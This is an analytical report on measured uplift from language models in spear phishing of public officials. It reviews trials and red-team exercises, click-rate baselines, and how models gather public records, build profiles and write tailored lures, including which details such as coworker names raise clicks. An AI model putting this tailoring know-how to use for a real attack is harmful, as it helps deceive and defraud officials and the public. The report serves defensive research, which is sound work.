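# Measured Uplift from Language Models in Spear Phishing of Public Officials

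## Spear phishing, public bodies and the meaning of uplift

Phishing is fraud by message, in which an attacker writes to someone under a false identity to get a password, a payment or a way into a computer system. The official definitions that NIST, the US standards agency, collects differ in wording, but all describe deception aimed at information the recipient should keep private.

Most phishing sends the same deceptive message to many people, whereas spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Tailoring used to require a person to spend time reading about the target and writing the email. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do both. Whether that makes attacks on public officials more successful, cheaper or both is an empirical question, and the answer depends surprisingly heavily on what is compared with what. "Officials" covers the elected members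 and staff of public bodies such as government departments, legislatures, municipalities and public universities.

MITRE's *Phishing*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, applies the term "spear phishing" to any attack on a specific individual, company or industry. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for messages tailored to each recipient. This report uses the narrower definition because tailoring to the individual is the work that a model takes over. A single email written for every town clerk in a county therefore counts as generic phishing here, although it would be spear phishing under MITRE's definition.

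### One clerk, two emails

Ruth Alder, an invented official, is the clerk of a town of 4,000 people. On Monday she gets an email warning that her mailbox is almost full and that she must sign in within 24 hours or lose messages. Fifty thousand other people get the same email. On Tuesday she gets a second email, which greets her by name and appears to come from an engineer at the firm that, according to the council's published minutes, is repairing the footbridge. It says that one drawing in the papers for Thursday's meeting is out of date and gives a link, supposedly to the corrected version.

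*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on phishing written by language models, breaks a phishing message into a false pretext, a requested action, cues that push the reader to comply, and the link or other device that makes the action possible. Both emails to Alder have all four. One uses a deadline as pressure and the other uses a meeting, and each ends in a link. They differ mainly in the pretext. Almost anyone could believe their mailbox is full, but few would find it a compelling reason to act. The pretext about the footbridge drawing uses only public facts. It would mean nothing to most of the fifty thousand, but to Alder it looks like ordinary work.

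### From delivery to harm

A phishing message has to pass through several steps before anyone suffers a loss. The mail system delivers it, the recipient opens it, clicks the link, and submits a password on the page behind the link. The attacker then takes over the account and uses it to do harm. Some recipients drop out at every step, so the chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(delivered) × P(opened, if delivered) × P(clicked, if opened) × P(password submitted, if clicked) × P(account taken over, if submitted) × P(harm, if taken over)

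Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 messages. Filters and dead addresses stop 100 of them. Of the 900 people who receive one, 600 open it, 90 click and 30 type in a password. A second login check blocks the attacker from all but eight of those accounts, and two of the eight lead to real damage. The attack's "success rate" depends on which outcome counts as success and which messages are included in the total. Clicks alone amount to 9% of messages sent, 10% of messages delivered or 15% of messages opened.

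Not every attack follows this route. A link may install malicious software without the victim entering a password, and MITRE has a separate entry, *Phishing for Information*, for attempts to obtain passwords and other information. A fraudulent invoice needs no link if the victim pays it.

Most trials follow the attack only as far as the click. Czybik and colleagues measured clicks, though they acknowledge that an attacker may want passwords, a route for malware or control of a network. They ran their trial as a simulated phishing exercise, an authorised test in which an organisation sends its own staff harmless phishing messages. Anyone who clicked landed on a page of safety advice. The university had also set its spam filter to let the messages through, so the trial did not test whether they could get past it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) also report click-through rates in *Evaluating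 Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

There are good ethical reasons to stop at the click, but doing so leaves stolen accounts unmeasured. Tailoring that doubles clicks also doubles stolen accounts only if people who click on tailored messages submit their passwords, and lose their accounts, at the same rate as people who click on generic ones. They might do so less often, because a request for a password seems out of place with a footbridge drawing, or more often, because they have already accepted the story, and click data cannot show which.

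### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the change in an attacker's results caused by using a language model, compared with a stated baseline. Write p₀ for the success rate in the baseline and p₁ for the success rate with the model. There are two ways to express the change:

- relative uplift = p₁ / p₀
- absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀, in percentage points

If 4% of recipients click on the baseline message and 10% click on the model's message, the relative uplift is 2.5 and the absolute uplift is 6 percentage points, or 60 extra clicks per thousand messages. Either figure can mislead on its own. A rise from 0.4% to 1% has the same relative uplift but adds only six clicks per thousand. The absolute uplift is also 6 points when the rate rises from 40% to 46%, though the relative uplift is then only 1.15.

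Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main measure of how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. The ratio has no units, so evaluators can compare results from very different tasks. It becomes infinite when the baseline is zero, which they treat as a warning that someone can now do what they could not do before. This seldom happens in phishing, because even crude generic messages get some clicks, so the quantity of interest is nearly always a change from one positive rate to another.

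How much an attacker gains from a better message also depends on the size of the target. Czybik and colleagues point out that a single compromised account is often enough to get an attacker into an organisation's systems. In a town hall with 12 staff, if each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.96¹², or 39%, at a click rate of 4%, and 72% at a click rate of 10%. In a ministry with 500 staff, it is above 99.9% at both rates. An attacker who needs only one click, from anyone, therefore gains a great deal from the better message at the town hall and practically nothing at the ministry.

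Organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents. The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI safety institute applies it to help for people who intend harm. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers "treatment effect", since "uplift" presupposes an improvement. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the word in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* but call it a misnomer, because some studies find that AI does not help. In what follows, uplift can be positive, zero or negative. A ratio below 1 means that the attacker would have done better without the model.

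### Compared with what?

Three different baselines turn up in discussions of phishing, often without a label.

A model's tailored email can be compared with three baselines. Comparing it with a generic message shows what automated tailoring achieves over mass mailing. Comparing it with a tailored message written by a skilled person tests whether the model writes as well as an expert. The third baseline is what the same attacker would have done without the model, given the same skill, time and search engine. That might be a clumsy attempt at tailoring, a generic mailing, or nothing.

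The choice of baseline can turn a large effect into no effect. Heiding and colleagues divided 101 participants among four kinds of email. In the control group, which received ordinary scam emails, 12% clicked. Emails written by human experts drew clicks from 54%, as did fully automated emails, and those a model wrote with human help drew clicks from 56%. The automated emails had a relative uplift of 4.5 and an absolute uplift of 42 percentage points over the scam emails, but no uplift over the experts' emails. With roughly 25 people in each group, the estimate of no uplift is rough, but the two comparisons clearly differ.

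Czybik and colleagues found a similar split on a much larger scale, except that their model did worse than the human writer. Their headline click rate for the model's tailored messages, 10.0%, is a share of messages sent, while their other rates are shares of messages delivered. As a share of messages delivered, the rate for the tailored messages is 10.4%.

| Baseline for the model's tailored messages | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
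|---|---|---|
| Generic message written by people | 54% against 12%: 4.5 times, +42 points | 10.4% against 4.1%: 2.5 times, +6 points |
| Tailored message written by an expert | 54% against 54%: 1.0 times, 0 points | 10.4% against 24.2%: 0.4 times, −14 points |
| Same attacker without the model | no comparison | no comparison |

It is easy to leave out half of such a result when repeating it. In the introduction to their survey, Chen and colleagues give click-through rates of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. They attribute these figures to industry reports and give none for human experts. The two figures are equally consistent with tailoring making phishing more than four times as effective, no matter who or what writes the messages, but a reader who sees only those figures will attribute the increase to AI.

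The empty bottom row of the table is important. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that the proper baseline for uplift is a person working alone with web search and other ordinary tools. Measuring uplift against that baseline requires giving the model to some would-be attackers and withholding it from others. The phishing trials in the table instead compare messages. Their participants are recipients, and specialists wrote the human spear phishing messages; in the study by Czybik and colleagues, the writer was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing. An expert's success rate is a poor estimate of what a novice would achieve alone. If a novice would reach 5% alone, a model that reaches 10% doubles that person's success rate, even though it falls well short of the specialist.

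Even a careful version of this baseline is getting harder to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that the usual control group has internet access but no AI, and that search engines now have AI built in. Researchers who run uplift studies raised the same concern with Paskov and colleagues. A control group always has some technology available, and readers misjudge the uplift when a study doesn't say what it is.

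### Why officials, and which officials

Officials were attractive targets before language models existed, partly because their names and duties are public. Czybik and colleagues advise organisations to publish fewer personal details, but concede that universities and public-sector bodies cannot realistically remove names, roles and email addresses, because transparency and daily business depend on them. Fraudsters already exploit this information. ABC7 San Francisco's *Marin County warns of phishing scam targeting building permit applicants* (2026) reports that in June 2026 permit applicants in the California county received fake invoices in emails that carried the name of its community development director and official-looking language about the status of their projects. Morgan (2026), in *Cleveland warns of scammers posing as city employees, demanding thousands*, reports a similar fraud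 in the name of that city's planning director. The intended victims in both places were members of the public, but a fraudster posing as an applicant could use the same details to deceive an official.

Officials also have to answer strangers. A company can tell its accountants to ignore emails from unknown senders, but a town clerk who did that would be failing at the job, because residents, contractors, journalists and lawyers all write for a first time, often with an attachment or a link. The footbridge email works on Alder partly because she has a duty to open it.

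An attacker who takes over an official's account may be able to reach a public agency's data and systems. In *Exposing the Phish*, an experiment with 1,276 officials in four German municipalities, Koddebusch (2022) argues that public agencies attract criminals because they hold so much data about citizens and businesses. Agencies also run payments and emergency services. GovTech's *After Cyber Attack, Chelan County, Wash., Recovers Server* (2026) reports that a malware attack in May 2026 cut the county off from the financial server it needed to process its payroll. In August, malicious software in the network of Suisun City, California, disrupted emergency call routing, police and fire dispatch, and access to records, according to SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident amid rise in attacks* (2026). These cases show what attackers can damage once inside, however they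 got in, but neither is evidence about phishing.

These reasons apply more strongly to some people than to others. A minister or member of parliament has a long public record of speeches, votes, trips and acquaintances, and may have staff who read their email first. An attacker would probably want confidential information or political influence, and a foreign intelligence service may think that worth weeks of a specialist's time. A clerk in a small municipality has a shorter public record and usually opens their own email, perhaps with little technical support. An attacker would want a payment, a set of records or a foothold in the network, and hardly anyone would spend a week trying to get that.

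The two attacks call for different baselines. Without a language model, the minister's attacker would probably have written a tailored message by hand, so the fair comparison is with a human expert. Heiding and colleagues found no uplift on that comparison, and Czybik and colleagues found a loss. The clerk's attacker would probably have sent the mailbox warning, so that is the baseline for the clerk. Czybik and colleagues place automated spear phishing between indiscriminate mailings and sophisticated attacks on selected individuals, and think it will appeal most to criminals who want many victims and don't much care who they are. If they are right, the risk changes more for people like Alder, whom nobody previously had a reason to research.

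## From public records to a tailored message

Whoever wrote the footbridge email had to find the council's minutes, notice that Ruth Alder handles the meeting papers, and turn those facts into a believable request. Published studies automate this work in three stages: collecting public information about the target, condensing it into a profile, and writing a message from the profile. Czybik and colleagues give the clearest account of each stage, because they ran all three on a whole university's staff and examined the output.

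### Three stages and how they fail

Collection often starts with just a name or an email address and ends with a few web pages that may be about the target. Czybik and colleagues searched the web for each email address and kept the text of the first five results. They could link public information to 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees. They found nothing to tailor a message with for the rest, so the most common failure at this stage is finding no information.

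Finding the wrong person is worse, because the error carries unnoticed into every later step. *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately models gather the contact details of computer science professors at ten universities. GPT-4o, when able to search the web and open pages, found the names of 570 professors. It got the email address right for 95.9% of them, the office for 91.2% and the phone number for 71.4%. The scoring was generous because the researchers asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any one answer was right. The model did worse on offices and phone numbers when it saw only search-result snippets, because these often mix up several people. Without web access, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed 1,384 names, of which 795 were correct.

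At the profiling stage, a model reads the collected pages, discards menus and other people's entries, and writes a short description of the target's job, employer and interests. If another Ruth Alder coaches swimming two counties away, the clerk's profile may wrongly mention a swimming club. Czybik and colleagues gave extra weight to pages that contained the target's own email address, but still found some profiles that blended people with similar names. They also found that the more material the model had to condense, the less of its wording the profile kept, partly through harmless paraphrase and partly through omission or speculation. After reading the emails, they named the quality of the profiles as the main limitation, though it can probably be reduced. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the smaller models they had run on their own hardware, and Heiding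 and colleagues' tool produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases.

The last stage takes the profile and a false identity for the sender and produces a finished email. The typical fault here is drift, where the message strays from the facts meant to make it convincing. An email to Alder might start with the footbridge and end by inviting her to a seminar on rural infrastructure, which is plausible but unrelated to Thursday's meeting. At the German university, the typical email reused fewer than a fifth of the words in the profile. Drift was greatest for the people with the most detailed profiles, who also clicked less often.

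Models also pad their emails with invented names. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five models write 17,916 emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram users. A user's posts contained eight or nine distinct names of people, organisations, places and the like. The emails contained between 17 and 50, most of them made up. The message usually included only one or two real details about the user, such as a recent trip or a taste in music. This also explains why the attack needs so little material. Ten posts were enough, and further ones added almost nothing new.

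An email can therefore look very personal even if it contains only one true fact. The invented details matter more when the target can check them. Alder can't know every engineering consultancy in the region, so an invented one may pass, but she would probably notice an invented colleague because she knows everyone in her town hall of twelve people.

### Six hundred members of parliament

In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) was one of the first people to run the whole sequence. He collected the Wikipedia page of every British member of parliament elected in 2019, and GPT-3.5 condensed the pages into short biographies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote individual emails to more than 600 members that mentioned their constituencies, parties and personal interests. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours for the main steps.

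The paper prints emails by three generations of OpenAI's models, and the writing improved quickly from one to the next. In each email, an invented constituent asks an MP to open an attached report. GPT-3's email was about the British economy and could have gone to any MP. GPT-3.5's mentioned the constituency but was vague about the MP. GPT-4's praised the MP's languages and knowledge of European affairs, mentioned a family background in the trade unions, and offered a report on local inequality to match. Hazell concedes that parts of the emails sound exaggerated or contrived. An open-weight model of the time wrote some emails about as good as GPT-3.5's and others that had no relevance to the recipient.

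Hazell's abstract gives the cost as a fraction of a cent per email, but the discussion later in the paper gives that figure only for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 wrote better emails, at a few cents each. Even at three cents each, 600 emails would cost $18.

Hazell did not send any of the emails, test them against a spam filter or ask a panel of readers to rate them, so the judgement that they were realistic is Hazell's own. The study shows that the attack was feasible and cheap. It gives no success rate for officials or anyone else, although later writers sometimes cite it next to studies that do.

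Members of parliament were also an unusually easy case. Each has a Wikipedia article about one clearly identified person, already condensed by volunteers, which left little room for error in the first two stages. An attacker targeting a municipal clerk, who has no such article, must piece together a profile from minutes, staff lists and local news, which introduces the risk of mistaken identity and speculation. The study is best read as history, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the contrived prose and 2023 prices are no guide to what an attacker would get today.

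### Asking readers instead of targets

Later researchers showed people generated messages but seldom sent them to their inboxes. Chen and colleagues surveyed 56 studies and conclude that most of this research examines whether a model's output looks like plausible phishing, while fewer studies measure outcomes an attacker wants, such as clicks, disclosures or payments. They find that messages from models tend to contain fewer spelling and grammar mistakes and use a wider range of persuasive appeals than human-written phishing, which relies on authority and scarcity. But Chen and colleagues warn against treating fluent or convincing text as evidence that the phishing works.

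They make a related point about studies that ask people to guess whether a machine wrote a message. Someone can recognise a model's prose without suspecting fraud, and can suspect fraud and still click. Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, ran a pilot in which volunteers ranked text messages that GPT-4 and human authors had tailored to them. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the GPT-4 messages were more persuasive, and participants were poor at telling who had written what. However, a ranking only puts the messages in order, so it doesn't show how many of them, if any, would have worked on a real phone.

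Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues showed 70 people in the United States five emails each, three malicious and two harmless. Half the participants saw malicious emails generated by the models, and the other half saw ones from a collection of real phishing reports. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers gave the generated emails an average suspicion score of 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. They found the generated emails slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones, which were genuine office mail from the archive of the energy company Enron and scored about 3.

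One limit on what that gap can show is that the participants were not the people the emails described. They saw screenshots without personal identifiers and had no way to check facts, so they could not have identified a phishing email by noticing a fabricated colleague or event. The same setup may have made the harmless emails look more suspicious, because a stranger's office correspondence can seem odd out of context.

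The baseline also limits the comparison. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used language models to pick out the spear phishing from 6,000 reported emails, which left 3,937. A panel of models that scored those emails for quality found personal details in only 8.6% of them, against 75% to 92% of the generated ones. By the definition used in this report, most of the "real spear phishing" was generic. The collection also included only emails that someone had reported, so the most convincing real attacks are probably missing. The difference between 2.75 and 4.44 therefore combines the effects of using a model, tailoring the message, and comparing new messages with ones that had already been reported.

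### Which details help

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, compared phishing emails with four levels of tailoring. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States and asked them for their name, employer, job title, job responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o wrote eight emails to each participant, two at each level. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete or report it. Four emails failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

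| Information given to the model | Average convincingness | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| + name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| + job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| + coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the most detailed emails drew clearly more stated clicks than the least detailed ones. The smaller rises in between could be due to chance. Stated clicks rose from 31.9% at the bottom level to 43.0% at the top, a difference of 11 points and a ratio of 1.35. Francia and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.29 between these two levels, which is easy to misread as a doubling of clicks.

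Mentioning a coworker seems to account for most of the effect of the added detail. In 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, a named sender mentioned the participant's real coworker, and participants chose the link in 47.3% of responses to those emails. By subtraction, the rate for the other 58 was about 21%, lower than for emails that mentioned only the employer. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4o chose the senders itself and the 58 emails may have differed in other ways.

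Participants also explained what they had found convincing or suspicious about their highest- and lowest-rated emails. In 220 of 329 remarks about personal details, they said the details made the email more convincing, usually because they matched a task the person really does. The other 109 remarks were mostly about details that were vague or wrong. One participant was told to bring lesson plans but doesn't write them. Another got an email that claimed to be from an events team, which their workplace doesn't have. Participants said an offer of a gift or benefit helped in 72 of 95 remarks on the subject, and they were almost evenly divided on deadlines and pressure.

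In 123 of 161 remarks about what the email asked for, participants counted the request against the email. Requests for passwords were a particular warning sign, which hints that some people who click on a tailored message would stop at the login page. The channel was the most damaging cue. In 58 of 62 remarks about it, participants said that such a message would normally have come another way, such as by phone or office chat.

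These findings imply both a risk and a protection for an official like Alder. Published council minutes routinely include coworkers' names and shared projects, which would be hard to discover about most office workers. But no public record shows that the engineer always phones before sending a drawing.

More detail also reduced reporting. Among responses that did not choose the link, the share that reported the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share that deleted it rose from 14% to 20%. This matters to a small public body because deleting the email doesn't warn anyone else.

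The study favors the attacker, though, because participants typed in the facts about themselves and the model always worked from a correct profile. The results show what tailoring can add when collection and profiling go perfectly. The complaints about lesson plans and imaginary teams suggest that the benefit could shrink quickly when either step goes wrong.

### Stated clicks and real ones

Kim and colleagues came closer to the full sequence, because their models had to look up the targets. They generated seven emails for each of 60 participants from only an email address, and asked participants what they would do if they received them. For an ordinary message with no request for a password, Claude with web search had the best result, 26.67%. The highest result across all seven types was 46.67%. This is the share of people who ticked a box in a survey, although the abstract describes it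 as a boost to the click rate. Participants never received the emails, so the study did not measure clicks.

The same survey shows that ratings of how genuine an email looks are an even weaker guide. About 13% of participants said they would click the link in an email written with web search even though they doubted it was authentic, so a study that measured only suspicion would have counted them as safe. They might click out of curiosity, habit or a feeling that they ought to check.

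Stated intentions have their own biases, which can make click rates look lower or higher than they are. People who know that every message is phishing read more carefully than they would on a busy morning, which lowers the numbers. Choosing "open the link" in a questionnaire carries no risk, which probably raises them. The survey by Francia and colleagues also had no option to ignore an email, perhaps the most common response to unwanted mail, so participants had to choose one of four more deliberate actions. Francia and colleagues say that their figures cannot estimate real click rates.

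Such figures may be far from observed behaviour. The survey's figures for its least and most detailed emails were 32% and 43%, against click rates of about 4% and 10% for generic and tailored messages in the trial by Czybik and colleagues. The people and messages differed, so the gap is not a clean measure of survey error, but it is large enough to reverse a conclusion about whether tailoring matters. At click rates like those in the trial, tailoring nearly doubled the chance that someone in the 12-person town hall would click. At the survey's rates, the extra detail would raise that chance only from 99.0% to 99.9%.

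## Small trials and red-team exercises comparing AI with human writers

A few teams have gone beyond surveys by sending model-written and human-written emails to real inboxes and counting the clicks. Some recruited volunteers, while others ran red-team exercises, in which an organisation authorises security specialists to simulate a criminal attack on it. Many of these tests were small, including the one by Heiding and colleagues that produced the widely quoted click rates of 54% for AI-written emails and 12% for control emails.

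### One hundred and one volunteers

For their 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers on and around university campuses and messages to university email groups, offering each participant a $5 gift card or a donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". They learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had recorded who clicked.

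The researchers divided the volunteers at random into four groups. One group received an advertisement for a paid research workshop, adapted from spam in the researchers' own inboxes. Another received an email the researchers wrote by hand, in which a respected academic at a top university offered places on a research project. For the other two groups, an automated tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a separate email, using GPT-4o for the searching and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing. One of these groups received the tool's emails unedited. For the other, two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before the email was sent.

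Of the tool's profiles, 88% were accurate, 8% had the right person but little useful information, and 4% described someone else. The tool had each volunteer's affiliation and field from the start, which helped it pick out people with common names. An attacker would often have the same help with officials, whose employers and job titles appear in staff directories.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
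|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Written by experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated, with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The last column shows the range of true click rates reasonably compatible with each result, calculated by the Wilson method, which the researchers also use for their error bars. The paper gives the number of clicks only for the expert group, so the other counts are worked out from the published percentages. Those percentages imply 26 fully automated emails and 25 with human help, but elsewhere the paper lists the reverse. A rate of 54% is impossible in a group of 25, because 13 clicks would make 52% and 14 would make 56%. The discrepancy hardly matters, since both groups produced 14 clicks.

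### How firm the comparisons are

The automated emails clearly beat the spam, by 42 points (95% interval about 17 to 61). Even a difference at the low end of that range would matter to an organisation.

The ratio is far less certain, because it depends on three clicks on the spam sent to the control group. Dividing 14 by 3 gives a relative uplift of 4.7, or 4.5 using the rounded percentages. One more click on the spam would have made it 3.5, and one fewer would have made it 7. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 14. It is fair to summarize the result as several times as many clicks, but a figure of 4.5 is much too precise.

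The equal click rates for the automated and expert emails are even weaker evidence. With groups of 24 and 26 people, the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 points lower than the experts' to 26 points higher. Heiding and colleagues planned the sample to detect a large effect, and they found one. Showing that two kinds of email work equally well would take many more people.

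In the German trial, Czybik and colleagues found their human writer 14 points ahead of the model. That gap is well within the range consistent with the smaller trial's results, so the two findings are compatible. The German trial deserves much more weight on this question because it is larger.

In the group with human help, the researchers corrected only 8% of the profiles, and although they edited the text of 48% of the emails, three quarters of those edits changed no more than a few words. They were therefore comparing nearly identical emails, and the results of 54% and 56% don't show that human skill no longer helps.

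### The emails behind the labels

In this trial, all 24 people in the "human expert" group received the same text with their own name in it, rather than an email researched and written for each of them. The text offered a cross-disciplinary project, to suit students and researchers in any field, and mentioned a deadline and limited places. Heiding and colleagues call it semi-personalised. The automated emails could draw on a person's recent projects, specific interests and collaborators.

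The trial therefore compared two dozen individual emails with one well-chosen pitch. A specialist with a full profile of each volunteer might have done better than 54%, in which case the model has not reached expert level. Alternatively, individual tailoring may add little when the recipients all want much the same thing. The researchers expect their pitch to fail with a more mixed audience. But people who hold the same office in neighbouring towns may be as alike as these volunteers were, and an attacker who found a pitch that suited all of them would have little need for profiles or for a model to write them.

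A formatting mistake makes the expert result harder to interpret. The link should have covered four words, but in 11 of the 24 emails it also covered the remaining 25. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 whose email was correct (38%). Heiding and colleagues suggest that the larger link attracted attention, or that the clumsy error made the sender seem human. They also say that chance could explain the difference, and it could, given groups this small. If the mistake did raise the click rate, a correctly formatted expert email may have done worse than the automated ones.

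The control email was unusually good for spam. In pilot tests, mail providers blocked several candidate messages, so the researchers dropped those and toned down the wording until every provider they tested accepted it. The final version mentioned researchers and a seminar, which made it somewhat relevant to people at universities. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click, but 12% did. Filters blocked none of the AI-written emails. Because filters stop much crude spam before anyone can read it, the uplift per message sent, rather than per message delivered, could be larger than the trial found.

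How the researchers recruited people probably had the opposite effect. Volunteers had just told a research team what they worked on and agreed to receive targeted emails, so they were more or less expecting a message about their own field, but not an advertisement for a paid workshop. Officials at work have not agreed to receive such emails. Many of the volunteers were also at a stage of life when an unexpected research opportunity is welcome, and one said they were looking for a job and had a background in the subject of the email.

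Participants' written answers afterwards support tailoring as a cause of the clicks. About 40% of those in the two AI groups mentioned personal relevance as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. The researchers sorted the answers by discussion and acknowledge that others might have sorted them differently. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender's address. The researchers had sent the emails from domains bought for the study, a weakness that emails from a colleague's stolen account would not have.

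All these click rates assume that the email reaches the inbox. Whether a model-based filter would have stopped the AI-written emails depended largely on the model. When Heiding and colleagues used models to score emails for suspicion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 AI-written emails from the trial, while GPT-4o flagged only 15% of them. GPT-4o did flag five of nine emails written by human experts.

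Claude also raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. At that rate, a clerk who gets 50 genuine emails a day would lose about nine of them and would soon switch the filter off.

### An earlier trial with the human writers ahead

A year earlier, several of the same researchers had found humans clearly ahead of AI. For *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent 112 volunteers an offer of a Starbucks gift card in the summer of 2023. One group received a real phishing email with such an offer, a second received an email written by GPT-4, and a third received one the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for deceptive emails from the work of co-author Arun Vishwanath. For the fourth group, GPT-4 wrote the email, and the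 researchers used the V-Triad to refine both the instructions and the result.

| | 2023 trial | 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the emails | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Automated email | one gift-card offer for the group | a separate email for each person |
| Expert email | gift-card offer with logo, name and university | research project offer with name |
| Control email | real gift-card phishing | adapted workshop spam |
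| Clicks on control | 19% to 28% | 12% |
| Clicks on automated email | 30% to 44% | 54% |
| Clicks on expert email | 69% to 79% | 54% |
| Clicks on combined email | 43% to 81% | 56% |

Each 2023 range shows the same results counted in two ways, not a margin of error. The lower figure counts everyone in the group. For the upper figure, the researchers left out people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up survey, because they might not have been reading their email. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the survey.

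Leaving out these non-clickers can only raise the click rate. The rate for the combined emails rose from 43% to 81%, which implies that only about half of that group remained, while the rate for the expert-written emails rose from 69% to 79%, with nearly nine tenths remaining. The lower figures are safer to compare because the remaining groups are no longer random. On those figures, the expert-written emails had a much higher click rate than GPT-4's, with the combined emails in between.

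Click rates depend heavily on the email and the recipients, so comparing the two trials does not establish that AI caught up with human experts in a year. On the lower figures, the experts' lead fell from 39 points to zero, but the automated emails gained only 24 of those points. The other 15 came from a fall in the experts' click rate, which reflects the change in emails and recipients rather than a decline in the experts' skill.

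Other changes make the two trials harder to compare. GPT-4's offer in 2023 went to a whole group and did not name their university, so the trial barely tested automated tailoring. By 2024 the researchers had a newer model, a tool that searched the web and a separate email for each recipient, and any of these could account for the rise. In 2023, people who did not click received the same email again three days later, which gave them a second chance to be caught. Every email in that trial also had a footer saying that it came from a research study, although only one participant mentioned it. All of the volunteers were expecting a gift card for taking part, so an email offering another one may have seemed less odd than usual.

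In the later paper, Heiding and colleagues argue that progress was rapid. They judged that 71% of the AI-written emails in 2024 needed no changes, against 25% in 2023. Every percentage they give for 2023 is a multiple of 25, which suggests that they scored very few emails, perhaps only four. They also compare the share of profiles that were accurate in 2024, 88%, with the same 25%, but the 25% measures writing quality, and the paper has no profile scores for 2023. Models very probably improved between the two trials, but the trials can't show by how much.

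### How 54% against 12% became an industry figure

The comparison became much better known after Microsoft (2025) included it in its annual *Digital Defense Report*. The report gives both click rates and adds that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. It cites the 2024 preprint by Heiding and colleagues for this passage. The figures match that trial exactly, and Microsoft gives no separate data for them. Readers could easily mistake the click rates for Microsoft's own observations because the company handles a vast amount of email.

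The passage does not mention that the recipients were about 50 volunteers from universities. It also leaves out the human experts, so readers may credit AI with the whole difference.

The trade press then credited the result to Microsoft. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* lists the two rates among the findings of Microsoft's report, citing The Register. This may also be why the survey by Chen and colleagues attributes the same two rates to industry reports. A reader who finds the figure in Microsoft's report, a news article and an academic survey could easily count three independent sources, though all three may rest on the same 14 clicks in one group and three in another.

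Microsoft's later *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reports a larger figure, a 450% increase in click-through rates. This is probably the same comparison with an arithmetic error, because 54% is 4.5 times 12%, which is an increase of 350%. A 450% increase from 12% would give 66%.

A small organisation could badly overestimate its own click rate by applying the ratio to itself. If a town's last simulated phishing exercise had a click rate of 4%, multiplying by 4.5 would give 18% for AI-written spear phishing. The German university trial, which had a similar baseline, measured about 10%.

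### A red-team exercise in Singapore

*Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes how, before ChatGPT existed, a red team at Singapore's Government Technology Agency compared GPT-3 with its own manual phishing methods. A commercial service intended for sales and recruitment analysed a target's public writing and suggested how to approach that person. GPT-3 turned the suggestions into an email, which a team member then edited.

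The editing was necessary. One reproduced email set a deadline in 2018 and contained a realistic but invented link. It also included an unprompted reference to Singapore's data protection law, which made the request more believable.

The red team ran three engagements, each with two stages. In the first stage, it sent mass phishing emails to find out who was susceptible, with AI-written emails going to 25, 117 and 10 people and human-written emails going to the same numbers. In the second stage, it sent AI-written spear phishing emails to five, ten and two of the susceptible people to try to get them to submit data. SC Media's *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input* reports that the AI emails did significantly better in two of the three engagements and that the human emails did slightly better in the other. In the smallest engagement, one click changed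 the click rate by ten percentage points because each group had only ten people.

The exercise did not compare spear phishing by the model with spear phishing by people, although its subtitle and the news coverage are about targeted attacks. Lim and colleagues explain that the human emails did so poorly in the first stage that the team did not follow them up with spear phishing. The model's win in two of three engagements therefore concerns mass phishing.

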